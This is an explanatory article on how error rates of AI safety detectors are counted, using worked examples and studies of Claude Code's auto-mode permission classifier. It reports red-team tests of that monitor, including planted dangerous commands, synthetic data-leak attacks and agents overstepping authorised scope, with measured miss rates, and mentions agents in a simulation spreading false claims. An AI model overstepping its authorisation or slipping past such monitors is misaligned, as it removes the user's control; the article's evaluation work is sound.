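# Precision and recall for AI safety detectors: denominators, averaging and missing true negatives

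## What a safety detector's error figures count

A safety detector is a classifier, or a language model working from written instructions, that decides whether an item breaks a safety rule. The item can be a user's prompt, a chatbot's reply, an action that a software agent is about to take, or a whole conversation. Researchers and vendors also call these systems guardrails, safeguards or moderation models. A flag is a decision that the item breaks the rule. The software around the detector then blocks the flagged item, sends it to a human reviewer or only logs it.

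Developers report a detector's mistakes as ratios such as precision, recall, false positive rate, accuracy and F1. Each ratio divides one count by another. Readers tend to notice the ratio's name and value but overlook the denominator, which can change the value greatly. In the example used here, the same detector looking for the same kind of harm is right 75% of the time or 99.6% of the time, depending on what the denominator counts.

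### Who relies on the figures

Developers need a detector's error figures to decide when an application should act. OpenAI's free moderation service, a typical case, returns an overall flag for each text or image, along with a yes or no for each category of harm and a score between 0 and 1 for each category, where a higher score means higher confidence. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, and warns that a policy built on them may need recalibration when OpenAI upgrades the underlying model. Developers therefore have to choose the score at which a message gets blocked, and they can't choose well without knowing how many errors each threshold produces.

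Users rely on the figures too, often without having read them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user for permission before it ran a command. In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default on several plans, so that a detector reviews risky actions in the user's place. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) justifies the change partly with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 143 of these 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the detector blocked 937 (89%).

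Regulators have begun to write precision and recall into their codes. In *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, recommends that certain platforms use hash matching against intimate image abuse, comparing a digital fingerprint of each upload with those of known images. Where the matching also catches near copies, the platform should strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall", review that balance at least every six months, and keep a written record of how it was reached. The text sets no number for either. The amendments were in effect by 30 September, according to *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* (2026), a survey of the regime by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The minister for online safety, Ian Murray, has since laid further measures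 before Parliament (*Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, 2026). They include a recommendation that relevant providers look for previously unidentified child sexual abuse images. Matching against known fingerprints can't find these, so providers will mainly depend on detectors that judge new material.

### Four outcomes and five ratios

To score a detector, an evaluator compares its decision on every item with a reference label, a second judgement that the evaluator treats as correct. People, models or both can supply the labels. Those for garak, an open-source tool that probes language models for weaknesses, come from a mix of human and model annotation, according to its *Detector Quality Metrics* documentation. Each comparison has four possible outcomes.

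- True positive (TP): the detector flags the item and the label marks it as harmful.
- False positive (FP): the detector flags the item and the label marks it as harmless. This is a false alarm.
- False negative (FN): the detector leaves the item alone and the label marks it as harmful. This is a miss.
- True negative (TN): the detector leaves the item alone and the label marks it as harmless.

Here, "positive" means "harmful" and implies no approval. Careful papers state this convention explicitly. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026), for example, names the unsafe class as the positive one. All the usual ratios are calculated from the four counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

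| Ratio | Formula | Denominator in words | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | everything the detector flagged | When the detector raises a flag, how often is the flag correct? |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | everything the labels mark as harmful | How much of the harm does the detector flag? |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | everything the labels mark as harmless | How much harmless material does the detector flag? |
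| Decision accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | every decision, flag or no flag | How often is a decision of either kind correct? |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | the flagged items plus the harmful items, so that correct flags count twice | How good are precision and recall taken together? |

Some evaluators report the false negative rate, or miss rate, instead of recall. It is the share of harmful items that the detector fails to flag, and it equals 1 minus recall.

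Precision and recall share a numerator, which makes them easy to confuse. Opitz (2024) distinguishes them as conditional probabilities in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*. For a safety detector, precision estimates the chance that a flagged item is harmful, and recall estimates the chance that the detector will flag a harmful item. Anthropic's 89% is a recall. Its denominator is 1,053 dangerous commands and includes no harmless ones, so a developer can't use it to estimate how often auto mode will get in the way of ordinary work. That requires a false positive rate, which Anthropic measured separately.

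F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector can't get a good F1 if either figure is very low. However, F1 counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which they rarely are in safety work.

### A worked example

Suppose a detector judges 100,000 conversations for harassment, self-harm and weapons, and reviewers label every conversation on all three categories. The detector makes 300,000 decisions, each with a label to compare it with. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

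| Category | TP | FP | FN | TN | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 900 | 300 | 100 | 98,700 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Self-harm | 80 | 20 | 20 | 99,880 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Weapons | 2 | 0 | 8 | 99,990 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

For harassment, the detector raised 1,200 flags, of which 900 were correct, so its precision is 900/1,200. It found 900 of the 1,000 conversations labeled as harassment, so its recall is 900/1,000. In the self-harm row, precision and recall are equal because there happen to be 100 flags and 100 harmful conversations.

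The weapons row shows why a precision figure is not enough on its own. Both flags were correct, so precision was perfect, but the detector missed eight of the ten conversations it should have flagged. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, warns that a guardrail model can reach high precision by flagging only a small part of the unsafe content. A detector can also reach perfect recall by flagging everything.

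F1 exposes both tricks. It is 0.82 for harassment, 0.80 for self-harm and 0.33 for weapons. garak ranks its detectors by F1 and sorts them into tiers, where the harassment row would count as "excellent" (above 0.8), the self-harm row as "good" (above 0.6 and up to 0.8) and the weapons row as "poor". The "poor" rating is fair, but the top two scores differ by only 0.02, and the higher one belongs to the row with lower precision. A service that calls an ambulance after every self-harm flag would need a different balance of precision and recall from one that shows a helpline number, and F1 doesn't reflect that difference. According to garak's documentation, the best detector for a given use may be one that favours either precision or recall.

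Only 1,400 of the 100,000 conversations carry any flag or harmful label. (The TP, FP and FN columns add up to 1,430 because some conversations appear under more than one category.) The other 98,600 have neither, so they contribute only true negatives, which some of the ratios include and others leave out.

True negatives (TN) don't appear in the formulas for precision, recall or F1. Suppose the operator runs the detector on another 100,000 conversations, all harmless, and it flags none of them. In the harassment row, precision stays at 0.75 and recall at 0.90, but the false positive rate drops from 0.30% to 0.15% and decision accuracy rises from 99.60% to 99.80%. Accuracy and the false positive rate both depend on the number of true negatives, so an evaluator who never counted them can't compute either.

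Ofcom wants platforms to consider, among other things, "the proportion of detected content that is a false positive". This is 1 minus precision, because its denominator is detected content, meaning the flags, but the wording makes it easy to confuse with the false positive rate. For harassment, the proportion is 25% and the false positive rate is 0.30%. Both figures correctly describe the same 300 mistakes, but a platform that reported 0.30% would be giving Ofcom a different measure from the one it described.

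### The detector that never flags

The detector in the example is right in 299,552 of its 300,000 decisions, a decision accuracy of 99.85%. That figure alone doesn't show that the detector is good, because a useless detector would also score highly.

A detector that never flags anything is wrong only on the 1,110 decisions labeled "harmful": 1,000 for harassment, 100 for self-harm and 10 for weapons. It is right on the other 298,890, or 99.63% of the total. Its recall is zero in every category, and its precision is undefined because there are no flags to divide by. The real detector finds 982 harmful items and raises 320 false alarms, so it makes 662 more correct decisions, which raises accuracy by about a fifth of a percentage point. In the weapons category alone, accuracy is 99.992% for the real detector and 99.990% for the one that never flags.

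Google's machine-learning course makes the same point with an example. If the positive class makes up 1% of the data, a model that always answers "negative" is 99% accurate but worthless. The accuracy figure is still correct in such cases. As Opitz explains, accuracy estimates the probability of a correct prediction in a particular data set, so it depends on how common each class is there. Where harm is rare, nearly all decisions are easy, and accuracy mostly reflects that. A report that quotes the 99.85% figure should therefore also give the 99.63% figure for comparison.

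A similar effect arises when an evaluator swaps the positive class. garak stores precision and recall for "hits" (responses that show the failure the detector looks for) and also for "passes" (responses that don't). In the weapons row, precision for passes is 99.99%, because 99,990 of the 99,998 conversations the detector didn't flag were harmless, and recall is 100%, because it didn't flag any harmless conversations. Both figures are correct, even though the detector missed eight of the ten weapons conversations. garak sensibly uses the F1 for hits as its main ranking, but a reader who sees "precision" and "recall" elsewhere has to check which class they describe.

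### Thresholds

Every count in the example belongs to one setting of the detector. Most detectors compute a score for each item and flag it when the score reaches a chosen cut-off, called the threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more borderline items, which reduces misses but adds false alarms; raising it does the reverse. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) reports results for a malicious-speech detector at several thresholds. At 0.10, the detector missed 1.55% of the malicious recordings and flagged 0.45% of the harmless ones. At 0.70, it missed 5.56% of the malicious recordings and flagged none of the harmless ones. Neither rate changed between 0.20 and 0.35. Some products, such as the platform in *OpenGuardrails* (2025), let the operator set the threshold. Elsewhere 0.5 is common by habit, but it can be a poor choice. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in South-East Asian languages, the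 F1 of two widely used detectors, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, peaked at a threshold of about 0.1 and fell at higher ones. Evaluators can avoid choosing a threshold by measuring the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists this area for each category, from 0.950 for sexual content down to 0.637 for threatening harassment. The area helps in comparing detectors, but an application runs at one threshold, and the area gives neither the misses nor the false alarms at that point.

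A language model that answers only "yes" or "no" has no visible threshold to adjust. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of a guardrail adapted to Taiwan, recovers a score from the probability that the model assigned to the first word of its answer. Without such a score, developers have to adjust the balance between false positives and misses through the wording of the instructions. Anthropic's auto mode does this in two stages. The first stage gives a one-word verdict under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. The second rechecks whatever the first flagged, using the same input and an instruction to reason carefully. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the error rates before and after the second stage. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the false positive rate fell from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, the miss rate rose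 from 6.6% to 17%, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data it rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

Lowering the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% nearly triples the misses, but it also lets the agent run much longer before false alarms stop it. Auto mode stops the agent and turns to the human after 20 blocks in one session. False alarms alone would reach that limit after about 235 harmless actions on average at the 8.5% rate, and after about 5,000 at 0.4%.

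## Choosing the unit and the population to count

The detector in the worked example makes 300,000 decisions about 100,000 conversations, and an evaluator can base an error rate on either number. Whatever the evaluator counts once is the unit. If the unit is a conversation judged against one category, the evaluator divides the detector's 320 false alarms by 298,890 harmless units and gets a false positive rate of 0.11%. If the unit is a whole conversation, the same false alarms fall on between 290 and 320 of the roughly 98,900 conversations that are harmless in every category, and the rate is about 0.3%. (It's a range because some conversations appear under more than one category.)

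Counting smaller units lowers the false positive rate further. Suppose each conversation has 20 messages and the detector judges every message separately. The 300 false alarms for harassment then come out of nearly two million harmless messages, so the rate for that category drops from 0.30% to about 0.015%, even though moderators have just as many false alarms to handle.

### Twenty-three rules for each action

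The gap grows with the number of rules that a detector checks. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) measured errors in both units for a product that Beno develops. The product checks every tool call (a single step that a coding agent proposes, such as a shell command or a file edit) against a list of rules about deleting data, reading passwords and so on. If a call matches a rule, the product can block it or ask the user. Users' tool calls are private, so Beno used synthetic ones. GPT-6 wrote and labeled 2,643 calls, Claude Opus 5.5 labeled them again without seeing the first labels, and Beno kept 1,108 of the calls sealed until the test.

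Each of those 1,108 calls has one label for each of the 23 rules, which makes 25,484 labels. Beno tested 24 models on them, first with a one-sentence definition of each rule and then with a fuller text that added examples and counterexamples. The results for one model, Jev 1.14, differ widely between columns. A "clean" action is one that all 23 labels mark as harmless.

| Rule text | Harmless labels flagged | Clean actions interrupted | Harmful labels missed | Hazardous actions missed altogether |
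|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition only | 2.49% | 77 of 252 (30.6%) | 10.7% | 3.1% |
| With examples | 0.83% | 12 of 252 (4.8%) | 1.8% | 1.3% |

Some gap between the first two columns was inevitable, because a false alarm on any of the 23 rules interrupts the agent. If each of k rules raises a false alarm on a clean action with probability f, and the rules err independently, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − f)^k. With k = 23, this gives 44% for the short definitions and 17% for the fuller texts. Jev interrupted 30.6% and 4.8% of clean actions, respectively.

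The measured figures can be lower than the calculated ones for two reasons. First, false alarms tend to cluster on the same action. A command that looks like a deletion might set off the rules about deleting files, discarding local changes and production systems, but the user is interrupted only once. Second, the calculation takes f from all of the roughly 23,500 harmless labels behind the 2.49%, and only 5,796 (252 × 23) of those come from clean actions. Most of the rest come from hazardous actions, since a command that deletes files is still harmless under the rule about sending messages. A model may well raise more false alarms on hazardous actions, which often resemble what a neighbouring rule describes. The pooled rate isn't enough to tell how much each cause contributes.

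Liquid d1-ultra, by contrast, interrupted more clean actions than it would have if its errors were independent. With the fuller texts, it had the lowest false positive rate of all the models, 0.23% of labels. Independent errors at that rate would interrupt 5.2% of clean actions, but d1-ultra interrupted 6.0%, or 15 actions. That means at least 15 false alarms among the 5,796 labels for clean actions, or at least 0.26%, so its false positive rate was slightly higher on clean actions than on the pool. Jev's rate per label was more than three times as high, but it interrupted only 12 clean actions. A difference of three actions is too small to rank the two models, but a developer who chose d1-ultra for its low rate per label would not have had fewer interruptions in this test. Beno advises developers to measure interruptions per action.

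The miss rate is usually lower when the unit is larger. The 768 hazardous actions in the test carry 1,610 harmful labels, about two each, so the model often has more than one chance to detect a hazard. With the short definitions, Jev missed 10.7% of the harmful labels but missed every hazard in only 3.1% of the hazardous actions (about 24).

Whether the other hazards matter depends on what each rule triggers. By default, the product blocks permanent deletion but only asks the user about a change to a production system. If a command does both and the model flags only the production change, the product asks the user about a command that the policy would have blocked, and the action doesn't count as missed. But an action flagged only by the wrong rule does count as missed, even though the flag would have interrupted the agent.

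A vendor who counted false alarms per label and misses per action could report 2.49% and 3.1% for the short definitions and leave out the 30.6%. Beno reports all of them. The agreement between the two labeling models also depends on the unit. They agreed on 99.9% of the labels, but they agreed on every label of a call in only 96.6% of calls.

### What reaches the classifier

An evaluator also has to decide which units belong in the count at all. The eligible population is every unit on which the detector could have raised a flag. In a product with several layers, the answer depends on which layer the evaluator is scoring. Claude Code's auto mode is such a product. Anthropic divides its tool calls into three tiers:

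- Tier 1 contains tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search, plus whatever the user has chosen always to allow. These calls run without review. (Auto mode sets aside any user rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code.)
- Tier 2 contains file writes and edits inside the project directory. They also run without review, since users can inspect them later through version control.
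- Tier 3 contains everything else, including shell commands, web requests and file operations outside the project. Only these calls go to the classifier.

An evaluator who scores the whole product counts calls from all three tiers. The classifier makes no decision on calls from the first two, but the harmless ones still count as true negatives, which lowers the false positive rate, and the dangerous ones count as misses.

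Within Tier 3, the false positive rate also depends on whether it is measured for the classifier's second stage alone or for the full two-stage pipeline. If all 10,000 of Anthropic's real test calls were harmless, the first stage flagged about 850 of them and the second upheld about 40. The second stage received only those 850 calls, so its own false positive rate is 40/850, or 4.7%. Anthropic reports 0.4% for the full pipeline, which is the same 40 calls divided by 10,000.

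Misses accumulate over the two stages. Among the 52 unauthorised actions, the second stage released about 11% of those the first had flagged, which raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. An engineer improving the second stage needs that stage's own rates (4.7% and 11%), while a user deciding whether to turn on auto mode needs the rates for both stages combined (0.4% and 17%).

### Where Anthropic's test items came from

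Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the 10,000 real calls were harmless, or whether they include Tier 1 and Tier 2 calls. Both gaps affect the 0.4% false positive rate. If Anthropic treated every call as harmless without checking, some of the roughly 40 blocks may have been correct, which would make the rate lower. If the sample includes calls that skipped the classifier, the rate among the calls it classified is higher. Anthropic says that most actions get permission before they reach the classifier, so in that case more than half of a typical sample would drop out of the denominator and the rate would be above 0.8%.

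The 52 overeager actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it. The set can't include dangerous actions that went unnoticed, so the 17% is a miss rate only for those that were noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and compare designs, which tends to make results on it look better than results on new cases. The first-stage figure of 6.6% can't come from a simple count, because 6.6% of 52 is 3.4 actions. Averaging over repeated runs would produce such a number, but Anthropic doesn't explain it.

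Anthropic generated the 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data as attacks, so their inclusion doesn't depend on anyone having noticed them. However, their mix reflects Anthropic's choices in generating them, not how often each kind of leak happens in real work. Because the harmful and harmless items come from separate collections, their counts can't be combined to calculate precision.

In August 2026, Anthropic published further figures for auto mode. All of them are percentages, but they have little else in common.

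| Reported result | Unit | Population |
|---|---|---|
| 11% missed (116 of 1,053) | dangerous command | commands planted in the sessions of paid testers |
| 7% missed, down from 12% | synthetic attack | attacks that Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted into records of real coding work |
| 2.4% contained serious unintended harm, against 6.3% with manual approval | session | sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged for review |
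| About 10% contained a block | session | one customer's sessions since mid-May |

The first row allows a fair comparison with human review because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands. The classifier blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. The testers' refusal rate still depends on which prompts are counted. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so longer sessions would have lowered the reported average of 13.6%.

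Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. Neither percentage in the third row estimates how often harm occurs in ordinary use, because the denominator includes only sessions that already looked suspicious. Comparing the two modes also assumes that the safety pipeline selects sessions the same way in both. If it tended to select sessions because the classifier had blocked something, the auto-mode group would contain extra sessions without harm, and its percentage would fall for that reason alone.

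The 10% in the last row can be consistent with a false positive rate of 0.4%. At 0.4% per call, a session with 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm if errors are independent. Anthropic presents the customer's figure as evidence that the classifier does "real work without slowing legitimate tasks". The figure shows that about 90% of the sessions ran without a block. But nobody labeled the blocks in the other sessions as right or wrong, so the figure would be the same if every block had been a false alarm.

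### The same 253 actions, scored twice

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode from outside Anthropic. They gave a coding agent 128 requests with a clear goal but an unclear scope, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared computing cluster. For each request, they fixed in advance which targets the agent was allowed to touch. The agent attempted 253 actions that would have changed something. Claude Opus judged whether each action stayed within the permitted targets. A human annotator rechecked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44.

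The classifier never judged 93 of the 253 actions because they belonged to Tier 2. Ji and colleagues report the results with and without those 93.

| Actions counted | TP | FP | FN | TN | Dangerous actions missed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 27 | 22 | 115 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| The 160 that the classifier judged | 27 | 22 | 64 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| The 93 that it did not judge | 0 | 0 | 51 | 42 | 100% | 0% |

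Dropping the 93 actions lowers the miss rate, because it removes 51 misses, and raises the false positive rate, because it removes 42 true negatives. Precision is 27 out of 49 (55%) in both of the first two rows, because only the classifier raises flags and none of the 93 actions was flagged.

The 81.0% measures how often a dangerous action went ahead. Someone deciding how to improve auto mode also needs to know how many of the 115 misses the classifier reviewed. It gave wrong verdicts on 64, and a better classifier could reduce that number. It gave no verdict on the other 51 because it was never sent those calls, so improving it would not have changed them unless Anthropic also sent it those calls.

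Ji and colleagues left out actions that only read information, because these change nothing and don't bear on permission. The choice is reasonable, but it has a large effect on the two ratios that include true negatives. If the evaluators had also counted 500 harmless read-only calls, and the product had allowed them all, the false positive rate for the whole product would have been 3.6% instead of 19.8%, and decision accuracy 82% instead of 46%.

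The 81.0% and Anthropic's 17% come from different populations, so the gap between them does not mean that one is wrong. Anthropic's figure concerns accidental overreach in its employees' ordinary work. Ji and colleagues built a stress test that places permitted and forbidden targets close together, and 142 of the 253 actions in it (56%) were dangerous. They say that neither of their miss rates is directly comparable with Anthropic's.

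The unit in this test is the attempt. When auto mode blocked a command to restart a service, the agent often tried again, and each block of a legitimate command added another false positive. Restart tasks accounted for 13 of the 22 false positives. Counting each intended restart once would have given fewer false positives.

Even careful evaluators can use the wrong denominator. Ji and colleagues report a false positive rate of 29.5% for the restart tasks, dividing 13 false positives by all 44 actions. Their formula for the overall rate divides by harmless actions only, of which there were 40, so the rate should be 32.5%.

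They also counted by task. With auto mode on, the agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely, compared with 38 when it ran with no permission check. This result alone shows that auto mode helped a little on these tasks, but not that it let through four out of five dangerous actions.

### Items with no verdict

Some units don't fit any of the four outcomes because a detector times out, a judge model returns an error, or a reviewer can't tell from the material whether the item is harmful. Evaluators often leave these units out without saying so, which can improve the reported figures.

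Suppose the detector in the worked example timed out on 1,040 conversations, 40 of which contained harassment, and the harassment row counted every timeout as "no flag". Its 100 misses then include those 40 conversations, and its true negatives include the other 1,000. Treating timeouts differently would give different results from the same run.

| Treatment of timeouts | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
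|---|---|---|---|
| Count as "no flag" | 75% | 90% | 0.30% |
| Leave out | 75% | 93.8% | 0.31% |
| Count as a flag | 42% | 94% | 1.31% |

How to count a timeout should depend on what the software does when the detector gives no answer. If it lets the conversation through, a timeout on a harmful conversation is a miss, and leaving it out overstates recall. If it blocks whatever the detector couldn't check, the 40 harmful conversations count as caught, but 1,000 harmless ones become false alarms and precision drops to 42%. Readers can redo the calculation only if the evaluator reports separate timeout counts for harmful and harmless items.

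Beno counts a provider's error on a harmful label as a miss, which is strict because in the actual product such an error makes the software ask the user for approval. The rule for clean actions is lenient. An error interrupts the user there too, but Beno reports errors separately and leaves them out of the interruption rate. An operator who wants to know how often users will be asked for approval needlessly has to add them back.

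*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a 15-day simulation of five towns whose inhabitants are AI agents, used a less cautious default. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 70,489 actions for rule violations in batches of 50. When a batch failed, the software recorded all 50 actions as non-violations. Nine batches failed, so up to 450 actions were counted as non-violations without a verdict from the model. Akkil and colleagues disclose this and describe their counts as lower bounds.

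The failures affect only about 0.6% of all actions, but violations were rare in some of the towns. In the town whose agents ran on Claude, the judge flagged 29 actions, and four failed batches left up to 200 actions unjudged. Akkil and colleagues trace the 29 flags to about six episodes, since a false claim sent to five other agents counts five times. If neighbouring actions went into the same batch, a single failure could have hidden a whole episode.

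Evaluators can avoid this doubt by stating how many items had no verdict, even when there were none. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a study of whether guardrails respect a user's authorisation, reports zero unknown decisions for its development runs. Ji and colleagues report that one of their 128 requests timed out before the agent produced any output. It adds nothing to the 253 actions, but the percentages suggest that it remains in the denominator of 128 tasks and counts as a task not safely completed.

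A missing reference label is harder to deal with than a missing decision, because the evaluator can't tell whether the detector was right. In Beno's test, 373 of the 25,484 labels were unknown or excluded, often because the call alone didn't contain enough evidence. For example, a command that pushes code to a remote repository may not show who owns the repository. Beno leaves out these labels, which are only 1.5% of the total, but the loss is larger when counted by action. The test has 252 clean and 768 hazardous actions. The remaining 88, or 8% of all actions, belong to neither group because none of their labels is harmful but at least one is missing.

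These 88 actions therefore affect neither the interruption rate nor the share of hazardous actions missed altogether. If all 88 were harmless, Jev's interruption rate with the fuller rule texts could be anywhere from 12 of 340 (3.5%) to 100 of 340 (29%). The upper end is unlikely, since Jev would have had to flag every unclear call. But the reported 4.8% excludes unclear calls, which a working gate also has to handle.

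## What goes wrong when true negatives are not counted

Beno left out the unclear labels on purpose and reported doing so. Evaluators can also lose units without noticing, most easily true negatives, because these often go unrecorded. The software around a detector often records only the units the detector flags, and reviewers may enter only the violations they find. The evaluator then has a list of flags and a list of violations, and the obvious way to compare them is to go through every unit on either list.

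```
flagged = all (conversation, category) pairs the detector flagged
harmful = all (conversation, category) pairs reviewers labeled harmful

TP = FP = FN = TN = 0
for unit in (flagged ∪ harmful):
    if unit in flagged and unit in harmful:  TP = TP + 1
    else if unit in flagged:                 FP = FP + 1
    else if unit in harmful:                 FN = FN + 1
    else:                                    TN = TN + 1
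```

The last line never runs, because the union (∪) of the two lists holds only units that are on at least one of them, and a true negative is on neither. The program gives no error message, and its counts of true positives, false positives and misses are correct. Precision and recall are therefore correct too, so an evaluator who checks only those two will find nothing wrong. But TN is still zero at the end, which makes every ratio that uses it wrong.

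The repair is to loop over everything the detector judged and the reviewers labeled:

```
for unit in all_units:        # 100,000 conversations x 3 categories
    (the same four cases)
```

The last case now runs 298,570 times. (The first loop can also drop a whole category that has no flags and no harmful labels, which matters when the evaluator averages over categories.)

### One detector, three accuracy figures

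In the worked example, the faulty loop visits only 1,430 of the 300,000 decisions. Some evaluators partly correct for the missing true negatives by counting all three categories for each of the 1,400 conversations that carry any flag or harmful label, which gives 4,200 decisions.

| Decisions counted | Correct decisions | Decision accuracy | False positive rate for harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged or labeled harmful | 982 of 1,430 | 68.7% | 300 of 300 (100%) |
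| All three categories of the 1,400 conversations | 3,752 of 4,200 | 89.3% | 300 of 400 (75%) |
| All three categories of all 100,000 conversations | 299,552 of 300,000 | 99.85% | 300 of 99,000 (0.30%) |

The detector makes the same 448 mistakes in each row, but only the last row shows how often it decides correctly. Someone who read "accuracy 68.7%" would expect almost one decision in three to be wrong, but only about one in 670 is.

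The 68.7% is a Jaccard index, which measures the overlap between two sets as the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union. The accuracy formula reduces to this index, TP / (TP + FP + FN), when there are no true negatives. Here the sets are the decisions the detector flagged and the decisions the reviewers labeled harmful, and 68.7% of the decisions in either set are in both. A detector that never flags anything has a Jaccard index of zero but an accuracy of 99.63%, so the Jaccard index is reasonable to report as long as the evaluator names it correctly.

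*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known 2018 competition on finding cells in microscope images whose organisers wrongly defined "precision" as TP / (TP + FP + FN). Several influential papers later adopted this definition. Under it, the harassment detector's precision would be 69% instead of 75%.

The 89.3% in the middle row has no such interpretation, because it depends on how many categories the evaluator lists. A fourth category that never occurs and is never flagged would add 1,400 true negatives and raise the figure to 92.0%. The 75% false positive rate for harassment is just as arbitrary. Its denominator includes 100 true negatives, conversations that are in the set only because they were flagged or labeled for self-harm or weapons. Without the self-harm category, at most ten of them would remain,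 and the rate would be at least 96.8%.

With the partial repair, false alarms can even raise a detector's measured accuracy. When a detector wrongly flags a clean conversation under one rule, the whole conversation enters the set, adding one wrong decision and a correct one for every other rule. With 23 rules, as in Beno's product, 22 of the 23 added decisions are correct, or 95.7%. A detector whose accuracy on this set is below 95.7% could therefore raise it by flagging more clean conversations.

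### Which ratios survive

A ratio is unaffected by missing true negatives (TN) if its formula doesn't contain TN. Such ratios include precision, recall, F1, the Jaccard index and the Fowlkes–Mallows index, which is the geometric mean of precision and recall.

Besides the false positive rate, five common measures at a single threshold are unreliable when true negatives are not counted. They are decision accuracy; specificity, the share of harmless units that are not flagged, or 1 minus the false positive rate; negative predictive value, the share of unflagged units that are harmless; Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between flags and labels after allowing for chance; and the Matthews correlation, the ordinary correlation coefficient between flags and labels. Kappa and the Matthews correlation are 1 for a perfect detector and about 0 for one that guesses.

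For harassment alone, the three ways of counting give these results.

| Measure | 1,300 flagged or labeled | 1,400 conversations | 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Jaccard index | 0.692 | 0.692 | 0.692 |
| Fowlkes–Mallows index | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| Decision accuracy | 69.2% | 71.4% | 99.60% |
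| Specificity | 0% | 25% | 99.70% |
| Negative predictive value | 0% | 50% | 99.90% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.130 | 0.176 | 0.816 |
| Matthews correlation | −0.158 | 0.194 | 0.820 |

The first five rows are partly redundant. The Jaccard index equals F1 / (2 − F1), so the two metrics always rank detectors in the same order, and Reinke and colleagues point out that reporting both adds nothing.

The negative values at the bottom of the first column come from how the loop selects conversations, although such values would normally mean that the detector does worse than guessing. Every conversation in the set has a flag, a harmful label or both, so any conversation without a flag must be a miss. Within the set, 75% of flagged conversations are harmful, compared with 100% of unflagged ones. A flag therefore appears to be evidence that a conversation is harmless, even though in the full population it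 raises the chance of harassment from 1% to 75%.

The area under the ROC curve fails for a similar reason. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area is the probability that a random harmful unit scores higher than a random harmless one. The only harmless conversations in the faulty set are the false alarms, which have the highest scores of all the harmless conversations. If the detector's scores order conversations no better than chance within the flagged group and within the unflagged group, the area for harassment is 0.95 over all 100,000 conversations but 0.45 over the faulty set. The precision-recall curve doesn't use true negatives, but it needs the false positives at each threshold, so the evaluator can plot it only if they saved the flags from the lowest threshold on the curve.

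*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) lists several incompatible formulas that researchers have published for the "false alarm rate" of intrusion detectors. Some papers divide false positives by all harmless units, which gives 0.30% for harassment. Others divide false positives by all flags (25%) or use the miss rate (10%), and one adds the miss rate to the false positive rate (10.3%). Only the first and last of these formulas require a count of true negatives, so a reader needs to know which formula was used before relying on the number.

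### As true negatives grow

The last two rows of the table end up close to two of the safe measures. Over all 100,000 conversations, the Matthews correlation is 0.820 and the Fowlkes–Mallows index is 0.822. Crall (2026), in *The MCC Approaches the Geometric Mean of Precision and Recall*, proves that this is no coincidence. (The first version of the paper dates from 2023.) The Matthews correlation is

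(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

Dividing the top and bottom by TN gives

(TP − FP × FN / TN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(1 + FP/TN)(1 + FN/TN)].

As TN grows without limit and the other counts stay fixed, every fraction with TN in its denominator goes to zero, and the Matthews correlation coefficient approaches TP / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)], the Fowlkes–Mallows index. The proof requires at least one flag and at least one harmful unit, because otherwise the index's denominator would be zero.

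For harassment, the fractions are already tiny. FP × FN / TN is 0.3, so the numerator is 899.7 instead of 900, and the two extra factors in the denominator are 1.003 and 1.001.

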